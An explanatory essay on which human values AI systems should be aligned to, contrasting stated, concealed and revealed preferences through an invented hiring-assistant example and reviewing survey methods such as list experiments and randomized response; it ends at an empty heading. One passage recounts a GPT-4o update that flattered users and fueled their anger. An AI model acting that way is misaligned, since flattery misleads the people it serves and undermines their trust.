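# Stated, Concealed and Revealed Values as Targets for AI Alignment

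## What could it mean to align AI with what people value?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people want or value. The technical part is finding ways to make a machine reliably pursue a given goal, and the normative part is deciding which goal to give it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the DeepMind researcher Iason Gabriel (2020) argued that no technique removes the normative question. A machine can learn good conduct from examples of human behavior, for instance, but someone still has to decide whose behavior to use and whether to leave out people who behave badly.

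Developers who hope to settle the question by consulting the public face conflicting evidence, because what people say they value often differs from what their behavior suggests. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which studies the same mismatch in language models, summarizes the usual explanation from economics and marketing: statements tend to reflect ideals, intentions and socially desirable answers, while choices are made in real situations with constraints and trade-offs. On sensitive subjects, some people also deny in surveys what they believe in private.

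### Three targets and a hiring assistant

An alignment target is whatever developers train or instruct a system to conform to. They could use stated values, which are what people say they value when asked directly. If they suspect that people are holding back, they could use a corrected estimate, which is a statistical measure of how common a value is after allowing for misreporting. Such an estimate usually describes a group and can't definitely establish what any one member values. Or they could disregard what people say and use revealed behavior, meaning the choices from which an observer infers people's preferences.

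An invented example, with invented figures, shows how much these can differ. A company plans to buy an AI assistant that draws up shortlists of job applicants, and it surveys its recruiters first. When asked whether the assistant should favor candidates of the team's own national origin, 10 percent say yes. The company then runs a list experiment, in which recruiters report only how many statements on a list they agree with, and half of them see one extra, sensitive statement. The average count in that half is 0.22 higher, which suggests that 22 percent agree with the extra statement. Finally, the company looks at past shortlists and finds that 35 percent of recruiters put forward people of the team's own origin more often than the applicants' qualifications would explain.

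If the list experiment worked as intended, about 12 recruiters in every 100 have a concealed value, meaning one they hold but deny or leave out when asked directly. The further 13 points, from 22 to 35, are harder to interpret. Some recruiters may rely on referrals from current staff, or screen for a language the team speaks, without thinking that national origin ought to count. Others may favor candidates of a particular origin without noticing. The 35 also may not include all of the 22, because a recruiter can hold a prejudice and never act on it, perhaps for fear of an audit.

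### Gabriel's six goals

Gabriel distinguished six things that a system might align with. It could follow instructions, doing exactly what a person tells it to do. The danger is that the person may get what they asked for but not what they wanted, as King Midas did when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. It could instead follow expressed intentions, doing what the person meant. This requires considerable knowledge of language and culture, and the intention may still be irrational, misinformed or harmful.

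An AI could also follow revealed preferences, meaning those a person shows through behavior. Gabriel saw advantages in this, since machines can observe behavior and economists have long studied the method. Some of his objections are technical. Many different sets of goals can explain the same behavior, so picking one requires contestable assumptions about how rational people are. Behavior also shows what people prefer only in situations they actually meet, which leaves out rare but morally important ones such as emergencies. His more serious objections are moral. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction. They have preferences, some malicious, about how other people should live. People who have never had much may also learn to want little. Gabriel warned that a machine that learned from such preferences could act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

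The other goals on the list are harder to observe. Informed preferences are what a person would want if rational and well informed, though such a person can still want to hurt someone. Interests are what is objectively good for a person, but stealing may be in someone's interest without their being entitled to steal. Values, in Gabriel's sense, concern what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. He preferred this last goal because moral principles can combine obedience to users with limits on what users may ask for. It leaves open who chooses the principles, which matters a good deal in the hiring example because the company surveyed its recruiters but no applicants.

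Revealed behavior is the only one of the three targets with a direct counterpart among Gabriel's six goals. A recruiter who says yes in a survey is giving an opinion about how the assistant ought to work for everyone, so the answer is neither an instruction nor an intention. Stated values come closest to Gabriel's last goal, since he held that in practice a machine can only align with beliefs about value. The corrected estimate is easy to confuse with informed preferences because both involve adjusting the raw evidence. An informed preference is what a person would want with better facts and better reasoning, whereas a corrected estimate corrects only the report of what a person wants, however ignorant or cruel that may be. The list experiment counts the 12 concealing recruiters even if their view comes from a false belief about foreign applicants.

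Even a perfect measurement of what people value would not establish that a machine should act on those values. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical.

### How human values get into a language model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then shape its conduct in post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage. Engineers first fine-tune the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and an update makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

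In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from human judgments. Raters see two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the best one. Engineers train a separate model, the reward model, to predict those picks, so that it can score answers no rater has seen. In the common version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to another is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's, so equal scores give even odds. If a share p of raters prefers the first answer, the formula implies a score gap of d = ln(p / (1 − p)).

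Developers also write principles down. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its model, Claude. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behavior aligns with the constitution's values. The company also engages crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It has since released version 5.2, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference in how Anthropic describes training.

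People's ordinary use of a model also shapes its training. According to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), an OpenAI statement, the company starts from the principles in the Model Spec and teaches its models to apply them partly through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI published the statement after an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which included an additional reward signal based on those buttons among several changes. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it after three days. By the company's account, the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. OpenAI had launched the update partly because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

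OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. The summary does not specify whether OpenAI uses those interactions as text to learn from or as signs of users' approval. Vendors and experienced professionals also create data for particular kinds of work.

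Current practice therefore mixes the targets. A constitution is a statement of the developer's values rather than the public's. A thumbs-up is close to revealed behavior. A rater's comparison falls between stated and revealed values, since it is a real choice but one made on request and for someone else's purposes. Whether raters shade their choices as survey respondents shade their answers is an empirical question. The corrected estimate, which adjusts for what people hold back, is so far only a proposal. Neither OpenAI's summary nor the training section of Anthropic's system card describes such an adjustment.

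The mixture rests on the assumption that preferences are concrete instances of values, so a machine that satisfies preferences will also respect values. Li (2026) spells out this assumption in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* but doubts it, because a person's choice may reflect a constraint or a trade-off with some other value. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. Clicking on a link may neither benefit a person nor reflect anything they care about.

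### Why an answer may not match a value

Suppose a recruiter tells the company that national origin should not count, but this answer does not match what the recruiter values. There are three possible explanations, one of which is that the recruiter is hiding something. The right remedy depends on which explanation is true.

A recruiter who conceals their view knows what it is but reports a different one, out of fear of the employer or a wish to look decent. Protection helps, so the company can make the survey anonymous or use indirect elicitation, a family of survey methods that includes the list experiment. These methods hide each person's answer while still allowing an estimate for the group.

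Other people have a view but cannot put it into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. The participants had little reason to hide their taste in lotteries and a financial incentive to write clear instructions. Yet agents that worked from the past choices predicted new choices somewhat better than agents that worked from the instructions. When an AI system in the same situation wrote the instructions, the agents did about as well as those with the choice data. The participants' preferences could therefore be adequately described in words, but the participants had trouble doing so.

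People may also describe their preferences correctly at one level and incorrectly at another. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined data on 1,396 people who first rated how much seven qualities of AI answers, including factual accuracy, mattered to them and then scored 29,347 answers. Participants who gave a quality high priority favored models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but they did not favor answers that did better on text measures designed to capture it. Length, formatting and other features they had not been asked about tracked their scores at least as closely as those measures did. Secrecy would not have made these reports more accurate. People in this position need to be able to point to examples or comment on particular answers, since participants who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight in their scores.

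Some people have no settled view, and survey researchers call their answers non-attitudes. Someone who has never considered whether software should weigh national origin will still tick a box, and may tick "no" because that is the usual answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and argue that asking is itself an intervention, because people often form a preference on the spot. They draw on decades of decision research showing that people view a medical treatment more favorably when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent mortality rate, and that stated preferences shift depending on whether people choose, rate or price the options. Inferring preferences from behavior does not reliably avoid this problem. Li cites experiments in which about half the participants made choices that do not fit standard models of rational preference.

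A list experiment can't help with a non-attitude, because the person has no hidden answer to recover. Information and time to think may help them form a view. If they still have none, the honest course is to record that.

Chen and colleagues note that researchers rarely separate the possible reasons why people's words and choices don't match. In the hiring survey, the company could at least look for signs of each. An answer that changes once it is private suggests that the recruiter was concealing their view. An answer that shifts consistently in one direction when the recruiter sees real shortlists suggests that they had trouble putting their view into words. An answer that changes from week to week with no pattern suggests that they have no view at all.

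### What each figure would build

How a figure of 10, 22 or 35 percent affects an assistant's behavior depends on the rule for combining people's values. Under a majority vote, the assistant ignores national origin whichever evidence is used, because all three figures are below half. But assistants that learn from feedback rarely work by majority vote.

Suppose the company gives each recruiter a personal assistant. If the company goes by stated values, the assistants of the 10 percent who said yes will favor candidates of the team's own origin. If it goes by revealed behavior, the assistants of 35 percent will do so, and some of those recruiters would object if they noticed. The corrected estimate cannot guide a personal assistant, because although the company has reason to think that another 12 recruiters in every 100 hold the view, the list experiment was designed so that nobody can find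 out which ones.

Suppose instead that the company trains one shared assistant with a reward model. Engineers treat each recruiter as a rater who compares two shortlists, alike except that one leans toward candidates of the team's own origin. They take the share who prefer the leaning shortlist from one of the three figures, and the RLHF formula converts it into that shortlist's score relative to the neutral one. The last column also assumes that the candidates on the leaning shortlist can start work sooner, which the reward model counts as worth one point.

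| Evidence | Share in favor | Relative score of the leaning shortlist | Relative score if its candidates can start sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated values | 10% | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Corrected estimate | 22% | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Revealed behavior | 35% | −0.6 | +0.4 |

With all else equal, every version of the assistant chooses the neutral shortlist. When the leaning shortlist offers an earlier start, worth one point, the version that learned from behavior chooses it and the other two still reject it. The version built on the corrected estimate rejects it only narrowly, and would switch if the advantage were worth 1.3 points. The version built on stated values would switch at about 2.2 points.

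## Why do people misreport sensitive values, and how do indirect questions work?

In the hypothetical hiring survey, the company inferred that 12% of recruiters were concealing a preference for candidates of their own national origin. Whether that inference is correct depends on why a recruiter would deny the preference and whether the indirect question removes that reason.

### Fear, reputation and self-respect

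*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) traces misreporting to three causes, one of which is fear of material consequences. A person who admits to benefit fraud may lose the benefit or face prosecution, and an employee who admits to misconduct may lose the job. Promises of anonymity don't always calm this fear, and sometimes the fear is justified. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, gave researchers only an ID that looked anonymous but could reveal who they were. A ZIP code, gender and date of birth together single out 87 percent of Americans.

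People also worry about what others will think of them. *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2021) reports an experiment in which students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, rated their agreement with statements on topics such as Confederate statues and preferred pronouns. Braghieri assured some students of anonymity and hinted to others that fellow students might see their answers next to their names. Answers in the public group were on average 0.24 standard deviations closer to the end of the scale that students considered acceptable on campus. The shift was larger among moderates and conservatives than among liberals. Students were assigned to the groups at random, so the hint of an audience must have caused the difference. Even the private answers may not be true, because students may shade an answer that nobody else will see.

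The remaining cause is self-image. Someone who thinks of themselves as fair may find it uncomfortable to admit a prejudice, even to themselves. Better privacy does not help this person, who already knows the answer and would rather not think about it.

Bursztyn and colleagues call the effect of all three causes social desirability bias. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, prefer the wider term sensitivity bias because a person who fears prison wants to be safe and may not care about looking good. They also note that some topics are so taboo that answering at all feels improper. People tend to skip those questions, so the bias appears as missing answers.

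### Four conditions

A topic is not sensitive in itself. On the theory that Blair and colleagues propose, sensitivity distorts a person's answer if and only if four things are true of that person:

1. They have someone in mind while answering, such as the interviewer, a spouse, the government or themselves.
2. They believe that this person or body can learn the answer, at least roughly.
3. They believe that it prefers a particular answer.
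4. They believe that giving a different answer would bring a cost, to themselves or to others. The cost may be embarrassment, a fine or violence.

All four concern what the respondent believes, so an honest and harmless researcher can still get distorted answers. At the end of the Afrobarometer, a survey in many African countries, interviewers ask respondents who they think sent them. Blair and colleagues show in their supplement that the answers vary a great deal and that the share of respondents who name the government differs widely between countries.

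The theory also explains why the same question can be sensitive in one place and not in another. Selling one's vote is illegal in the Philippines, but the authorities rarely enforce the law, which may be why Filipinos seem fairly willing to admit to it. Some people would hide a racist opinion from their colleagues but show it off to their friends. If a respondent has both audiences in mind, the pressures conflict, and it is hard to predict which way they will distort the answer.

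A paid rater who compares two chatbot answers about immigration for an AI developer may have in mind the developer or the contractor who assigns the work. The ratings are tied to an account, so the rater can assume that someone could look them up. The rater can infer from the written guidelines what kind of answer the developer likes, and a rater who often disagrees with other raters may expect to lose work. All four conditions can therefore hold even though nobody has asked about the rater's own values. They probably don't hold when the two answers are about a spreadsheet formula. And a rater who picks the politer answer to follow the guidelines isn't misreporting anything, since the developer asked for a judgment by its own rules.

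A chatbot user who presses thumbs up is in a different position from a paid rater. The user may know that the company keeps the conversation, or that an employer can read a work account. But few users have any idea which button the company hopes they will press, and usually nothing happens to them if they press the other one. Users may still misreport to protect their self-image. Someone who enjoyed a spiteful joke, for example, may not want to be a person who rewards it. The theory thus predicts less distortion in a user's click than in a paid rating on the same sensitive topic, though this is only a prediction.

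### Doubts that everyone hides

How much people risk by being honest depends partly on how many others are honest. Timur Kuran built a theory of revolution on this point in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). He used the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private preference, which he defined as the position one would take in a secret ballot.

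In Kuran's model, each person publicly sides with the government or the opposition based on reputation and integrity. Reputation matters because supporters of a side reward one another, and a larger side can offer more. Integrity matters because people dislike saying what they don't believe. They ignore any benefit from a change of government, because one person's declaration hardly affects the outcome.

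A simple version with invented units shows what follows. Let x be a person's private preference, from 0 for complete support of the government to 1 for complete support of the opposition. Let S be the share of people whom this person expects to side openly with the opposition. Suppose reputation is worth as many points as the chosen side's share of support, and integrity is worth 1 point minus the distance between the public and the private position. Then:

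- siding with the government is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x)
- siding with the opposition is worth S + x

The opposition is the better choice when x is greater than 1 − S. If every citizen of a country has x = 0.8, they all strongly prefer the opposition. But as long as each expects no more than 20 percent of the others to speak out, they all profess loyalty, which confirms their expectations. If some small event leads them to expect 21 percent, they all switch, even though nobody's private opinion has changed.

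Kuran used this mechanism to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. A CIA study in September 1977 found the Shah of Iran secure, 16 months before the monarchy fell. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. In *Now out of Never* (1991), a later article on Eastern Europe, Kuran argues that people who hid their dislike of communist rule misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. The historical cases fit the theory but test it only weakly, because no one measured what Iranians privately thought in 1977, and a theory that predicts revolutions will be surprising is hard to disprove.

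Braghieri describes two experiments that provide more direct evidence. Young men in Saudi Arabia underestimated how many of their peers supported women working outside the home, and when researchers told married men the true figure, they became more willing to let their wives take jobs. In the United States, Donald Trump's rise and his victory in 2016 made people more willing to express anti-immigration views publicly. The researchers attribute this to the election showing people how common those views were. A developer who surveyed stated values before and after that election might have mistaken what was mostly a change in candor for a change in values. A correction for concealment can also go out of date when people become more or less candid.

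Braghieri's students shaded their answers by different amounts, so a listener couldn't correct for the distortion by subtracting a fixed amount. His working paper estimates that public answers carried 25 to 50 percent less information about the students' backgrounds and behavior than private ones did, and Orlando, in *Political opinions under pressure*, gives 30 to 50 percent for the published study. Other students, whom Braghieri paid for accurate forecasts, understood the average distortion fairly well, but most failed to see that it depended mainly on political ideology. The campus audience was therefore less thoroughly fooled than the citizens in Kuran's model, but it still couldn't infer what people thought from what they said.

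### What the bias is, and when there isn't one

Sensitivity bias is reported prevalence minus true prevalence, where the difference is due to the sensitivity of the question. For the recruiters, the reported share is 10% and the true share is 22%, so the bias is −12 percentage points. A negative bias means underreporting.

A small bias doesn't imply that people are honest. If nobody falsely claims a view, the bias is negative, and its size is the true prevalence times the share of holders who deny the view. Of every 100 recruiters, 22 hold the view and 12 of those, a little over half, deny it. If only 2 percent held it and all of them denied it, the bias would be only −2 points. False denials and false claims can also cancel out in the total, so the bias can be small even when many individual answers are wrong.

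Misreporting here means only errors caused by the sensitivity of the question. Someone who confuses two elections and wrongly says they voted has misremembered, and more privacy would not correct that.

The definition compares a person's answer with their true value, so Blair and colleagues explicitly assume that each person has exactly one true value and understands that the researcher is asking for it. This assumption fails for non-attitudes, because the person has no true value to misreport. It also fails when there are "multiple truths". A recruiter may sincerely reject favoritism as a citizen but sincerely want it as the manager of a small team that works in one language. If the recruiter thinks as a citizen when asked directly and as a manager when given the list, the two methods will give different results even though both answers are sincere.

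People also can't report attitudes they aren't aware of, so Blair and colleagues limit their theory to attitudes and behavior that people can describe.

### Counting items on a list

Like the hiring survey, a list experiment hides the sensitive answer inside a total, because respondents say only how many items on a list apply to them. The researcher randomly assigns respondents to two groups. The control group hears only harmless items, and the other group hears the same items plus the sensitive one. The researcher then subtracts the control group's average count from the other group's.

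Random assignment makes the two groups alike, apart from chance, in how many harmless items apply to them. Any further difference in their average counts should come from the sensitive item, which adds 1 to the count of each person it applies to and 0 to everyone else's. The difference therefore estimates the share of people the sensitive item applies to.

Blair and colleagues work through a survey of 1,927 Kenyans about the 2007 election, which Kramon reported in 2016. The harmless items were seeing campaign posters in one's area, reading about the campaign almost every day, meeting a politician in person and discussing the campaign with a chief or other traditional leader. One group also heard an item about receiving money from a party or politician. The respondents gave these counts:

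| Count reported | Control group | "Received" group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 235 |
| 2 | 235 | 280 |
| 3 | 72 | 96 |
| 4 | 25 | 30 |
| 5 | not possible | 12 |
| **People** | **622** | **653** |
| **Sum of all counts** | **1,076** | **1,263** |
| **Average count** | **1.730** | **1.934** |

The difference is 1.934 − 1.730 = 0.204, so about 20 percent of voters received money. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample, is about 4.9 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 11 to 30 percent. The published table starts at a count of one, so these averages leave out anyone who answered zero.

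The direct question about receiving money gave a similar figure, which suggests that Kenyans had little reluctance to admit it. A third group heard a different extra item, about having voted for a party or politician because of the money. Their counts averaged 1.965, for an estimate of 23 percent, and the direct question gave a clearly lower figure. Apparently people were embarrassed to admit that the money had decided their vote. The list estimate for voting because of money is 3 points higher than the one for receiving it. More people can't have voted for money than received any, but the gap is well within the sampling error. *Electoral Clientelism in Kenya*, a book chapter on the survey, puts both shares at about 20 percent.

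Subtracting the averages gives the right answer only under two further assumptions, which Blair and colleagues set out in their supplement. "No liars" means people count the sensitive item if and only if it applies to them. "No design effects" means adding the sensitive item doesn't change how many harmless items people count.

The assumption about lying is weakest for people at the ends of the scale. The 12 Kenyans who answered five told the interviewer, in effect, that they had taken money. Others to whom all five items applied may have foreseen this and answered four. An answer of zero is just as revealing when the sensitive item is something people are supposed to endorse, such as support for a president. Researchers try to avoid both extremes by mixing common harmless items with rare ones.

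Design effects can arise because people judge items by comparison, so a shocking item makes the rest look milder. Respondents may also give a low count to distance themselves from the sensitive item, which lowers the second group's average and therefore the estimate.

List experiments can also fail during the interview. Kao and Lust, in *Using List Experiments to Study Vote Buying*, analyzed a list experiment in three countries and found that respondents revealed their answers to individual items more than half of the time. If a person says "yes, no, yes" aloud as the interviewer reads the items, the total no longer conceals their answer to the sensitive one.

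### Hiding an answer behind chance

An older approach asks each person a question whose meaning depends on chance. In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner imagined an interviewer who hands the respondent a spinner that points to group A with probability p and to group B with probability 1 − p. The respondent spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only "yes" or "no" to whether it points to their own group. The interviewer doesn't know which group the spinner picked, so they can't tell which group the answer refers to.

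If t is the true share in group A, a "yes" can come from a member of A whose spinner landed on A or from a member of B whose spinner landed on B. The expected share of yes answers, s, is therefore:

s = t × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p)

Solving for t gives the estimator:

t = (s + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

Suppose 1,000 recruiters use a spinner with p = 0.75, and group A consists of those who want the assistant to favor their own national origin. If 360 say yes, the estimated share in group A is (0.36 + 0.75 − 1) / (1.5 − 1) = 0.22, or 22 percent.

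The method only partly protects a recruiter's privacy. With these numbers, the chance that a recruiter holds the view is 22 percent before they answer, 46 percent after a "yes" and 9 percent after a "no". The researcher can change the level of protection by changing the spinner. At p = 0.5 the answers give no information about the person or the group, and at p = 1 the method is the same as asking directly. Warner described p as setting how the burden of cooperation is shared. As p moves from 1 toward 0.5, the respondent reveals less and the researcher has to interview more people.

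In a simpler version, the respondent flips a coin, answers truthfully after heads and says "yes" after tails, whatever the truth. If 20 people in 100 say no, they must come from the 50 or so who got heads. The other 30 of those 50 said yes truthfully, so the estimate is 60 percent. Unlike Warner's version, this one makes "no" a completely safe answer, so a nervous respondent who gets tails may say it against the instructions.

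Social scientists have been slow to adopt randomized response. *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) found surprisingly few applications half a century after Warner's article, despite many technical improvements to the method.

The crosswise model needs no spinner. The respondent reads two statements, one sensitive and one harmless, and answers either that both or neither are true, or that exactly one is. The researcher knows how common the harmless one is. *Nothing but the truth?* (Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch, 2021), for example, uses a statement about having a birthday in November or December, which applies to 15.8 percent of people in Germany. The birthday replaces the spinner, so the estimator is the same as Warner's, with p = 0.158 and s now the share who answer "both or neither". If 692 recruiters in 1,000 choose that answer, the estimate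 is (0.692 + 0.158 − 1) / (0.316 − 1), which is again 22 percent.

Neither answer proves whether a respondent holds the view, but in this example the chance is 60 percent for a recruiter who says "exactly one" and 5 percent for one who says "both or neither". A calculating respondent would therefore always choose "both or neither", but Hoffmann and colleagues think few people could work this out during a short survey. To test this, they asked 1,946 German university students whether they had crossed the street against a "Don't Walk" sign in front of children, and told about half of them to answer in a way that would make a good impression. That instruction sharply distorted the answers to a direct question but did not affect the crosswise estimates.

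People who can't tell which answer is safe may also not understand the question. If they answer at random, they pull the estimate toward 50 percent, and the error is largest when the true figure is close to zero. If 2 percent of recruiters hold a view and a fifth of all recruiters answer at random, the crosswise estimate will be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 50 = 11.6 percent, and almost all of the apparent concealment will be due to confusion.

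All these methods hide a person's answer from other people, so they should help when respondents fear material consequences or worry about their reputation, if they trust the method. The methods can't hide an answer from the person who gives it, so for self-image Bursztyn and colleagues suggest different remedies, such as asking what other people do or opening with a remark that behavior varies. Validation studies test whether the methods recover the truth in practice by comparing the estimates with records of what people did.

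### What the privacy costs

The noise that protects respondents also makes the estimate less precise. Statisticians express this as a variance, whose square root is the standard error. Blair and colleagues give formulas for the direct question and the list experiment. In these, N is the number of respondents, t is again the true prevalence, and u is the amount of underreporting, so that u = t − r. For the direct question the variance is:

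[t(1 − t) + u(1 − u) − 2u(1 − t)] / (N − 1)

This looks complicated but reduces to r(1 − r) / (N − 1), the ordinary variance of a reported share. For a list experiment with two equal groups, let C be the number of harmless items that apply to a person, and let D be 1 if the sensitive item applies and 0 if it doesn't. The variance is then:

[t(1 − t) + 4 Var(C) + 4 Cov(C, D)] / (N − 1)

Var(C) measures how much the harmless count varies from person to person, and Cov(C, D) measures whether it tends to be higher among people to whom the sensitive item applies. Blair and colleagues used typical values from past studies, 0.75 for Var(C) and 0.025 for Cov(C, D). With 2,000 respondents, a true prevalence of 50 percent and 10 percentage points of underreporting, the direct question has a variance of 0.24 / 1,999 and a standard error of 1.10 percentage points. The list experiment has a variance of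 (0.25 + 3 + 0.1) / 1,999, about 14 times as large, and a standard error of 4.09 points. A researcher would therefore need about 28,000 respondents in a list experiment to match the direct question's precision.

The harmless items contribute 3 of the 3.35 in the list experiment's numerator. Researchers can reduce that 3 by pairing harmless items that seldom apply to the same person, so that the number that apply varies less from person to person. They can't take this very far, because if exactly two harmless items applied to everyone, an answer of three would reveal that the sensitive item applied too.

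Methods based on chance do better on paper. Warner's formula for the variance is:

[t(1 − t) + p(1 − p) / (2p − 1)²] / N

It also applies to the crosswise model, which uses the same estimator. The table compares the methods for 2,000 respondents and a true prevalence of 50 percent, assuming that people follow the indirect methods' instructions perfectly.

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
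|---|---|
| Direct question, with 10 points of underreporting | 1.10 |
| Crosswise model, p = 0.158 | 1.63 |
| Randomized response, p = 0.75 | 2.24 |
| List experiment, typical items | 4.09 |

In this example, the direct question is off by 10 points however many people answer it, so even a precise estimate would be wrong. Researchers usually weigh bias against variance by adding the square of the bias to the variance and preferring the method with the smaller total. Blair and colleagues calculate that, by this standard, a list experiment is more accurate than a direct question only if the direct question's bias exceeds about 4 points with 2,000 respondents, or 5.5 points with 1,000. Showing that a bias exists is harder. With 1,000 respondents, a comparison of the two methods has an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias only if it exceeds 16 points.

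Better designs recover some of the lost precision. In a double list experiment, everyone answers two lists with different harmless items, and the sensitive item is randomly assigned to one of them. This roughly halves the variance. Researchers can also ask the direct question first and use the list only for people who say no, since those who say yes have already disclosed the sensitive answer. In published applications, this reduced the variance by 12 to 50 percent.

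A large national survey has enough respondents to make up for this loss of precision, but an employer may not. If the company in the hiring example had 200 recruiters and used a list with typical items, its estimate of 22 percent would have a standard error of about 13 points, and the confidence interval would run from below zero to 47 percent. A double list would reduce the standard error to about 9 points. The company still couldn't distinguish 22 percent from the 10 percent who said yes when asked directly, so it would have no good evidence that any of its recruiters were hiding anything.

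## How large is the distortion, and can the corrections be trusted?

Researchers have run hundreds of list experiments, and an average over many of them is much more precise than a single survey of 200 recruiters. Blair and colleagues looked for every list experiment run by the end of 2017, published or not, and found 487. They analyzed 264 of these, from 92 papers, in which they could compare the list estimate with a direct question and the original researchers had expected people to misreport in a particular direction. They measured sensitivity bias as the direct estimate minus the list estimate, so a negative value means that people underreport.

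| Topic | Expected error | Experiments | Average bias, in percentage points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Overreporting | 21 | +14 | +7 to +21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Underreporting | 13 | −8 | −16 to 0 |
| Vote buying | Underreporting | 19 | −8 | −13 to −4 |
| Voter turnout | Overreporting | 10 | +7 | −1 to +14 |
| Racial prejudice | Underreporting | 9 | +4 | −2 to +9 |
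| Religious prejudice | Underreporting | 12 | −1 | −7 to +4 |
| Negative attitudes to gay people | Underreporting | 16 | −1 | −8 to +6 |
| Positive attitudes to gay people | Overreporting | 5 | −2 | −19 to +14 |
| All topics, including others | Underreporting | 196 | −4 | −5 to −2 |
| All topics, including others | Overreporting | 68 | +12 | +8 to +15 |

Blair and colleagues conclude that the biases are typically smaller than 10 points. That describes the underreported items well, which make up three quarters of the total, but the overreported items average 12 points.

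Bias is largest in questions about support for authoritarian governments, which can imprison people for a wrong answer. In the most extreme study, support was 43 points higher when people were asked directly than in the list estimate. But a typical correction may not change the overall conclusion. The Levada Center, an independent Russian polling agency, put support for Vladimir Putin at 89 percent, and subtracting the average bias of 14 points would still leave 75 percent.

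Some false answers have little to do with how sensitive the question is. In the first American National Election Study, in 1952, 74 percent of respondents said they had voted, but official turnout was 63 percent. List experiments on turnout find an average bias of 7 points, with an interval that includes zero. Blair and colleagues infer that much of the error comes from people misremembering whether they voted.

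The averages don't reliably predict the bias in any particular survey. For a new study of vote buying, Blair and colleagues estimate that the true bias could plausibly be anywhere from −25 to +8 points. They also heard from many researchers who had run a list experiment, found nothing and never published the result, so the published record may exaggerate the bias.

Blair and colleagues were surprised to find that their estimates of how much people hide prejudice about race, religion and sexual orientation were all close to zero. The estimate for race even had the wrong sign, as if people claimed slightly more prejudice than they had. This matters for alignment because prejudice seems to be the kind of value people are most likely to hide from an AI developer.

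### What records show

Bursztyn and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They rely on studies in which researchers could check each person's answer against the person's actual behavior. In one, Markhof and colleagues surveyed firms in Uganda, 43 percent of which had evaded tax. Only 9 percent admitted it when asked directly, and 85 percent of the evaders denied it.

Other studies in the collection also found widespread denial. Among people known to have committed social security fraud, 25 percent admitted it to an interviewer and 19 percent to a computer. Only 58 percent of a sample of convicts admitted to a conviction. But some errors are small. In a large Norwegian study, 13 percent of pregnant women said they smoked, while blood tests indicated that 15 percent did.

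The contrast with the meta-analysis arises partly because Bursztyn and colleagues often report the share of people who deny something they did, whereas Blair and colleagues report the error in the overall rate. In the Norwegian study, 18 percent of smokers denied smoking, but there were so few smokers that the measured smoking rate was only 2 percentage points too low. In a study of the 2017 British election, 27 percent of nonvoters claimed to have voted, but the direct question understated the nonvoting rate by only 3 points.

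The choice of topics also matters. Records exist mainly for conduct that authorities or doctors track, much of which is illegal or shameful. A tax evader who answers honestly risks a fine, while someone who tells an anonymous web survey that they dislike a religious minority usually risks no such penalty.

The two teams also use different benchmarks. Blair and colleagues compare direct answers with list experiments, while the Ugandan study compares them with records. The Ugandan researchers also ran a list experiment, which put tax evasion at 20 percent, compared with 9 percent in direct answers. By Blair and colleagues' method, the bias would be −11 points, but measured against the records it was −34. If list experiments miss as much elsewhere, the averages in the meta-analysis are far too small. Uganda may be an unusually bad case, but Blair and colleagues themselves caution that their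 work is not a validation study, because nobody knows the truth for most of their topics.

Survey answers about attitudes can't be checked against a record of what each person thinks. Bursztyn and colleagues list racial and xenophobic attitudes among the subjects with no individual benchmark. A company can check whether a recruiter shortlisted someone, but it has no record of whether the recruiter thinks national origin ought to count. The closest thing to such a record is a secret ballot. Chou, Imai and Rosenfeld used the known result of a vote on an anti-abortion measure to reduce the variance of a list experiment's estimate by 88 percent. But a ballot result covers only the people who voted and the question they voted on, and it doesn't show who holds which view. So if a direct question and a list experiment give the same estimate of prejudice, both could still be wrong.

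### What it means for a method to work

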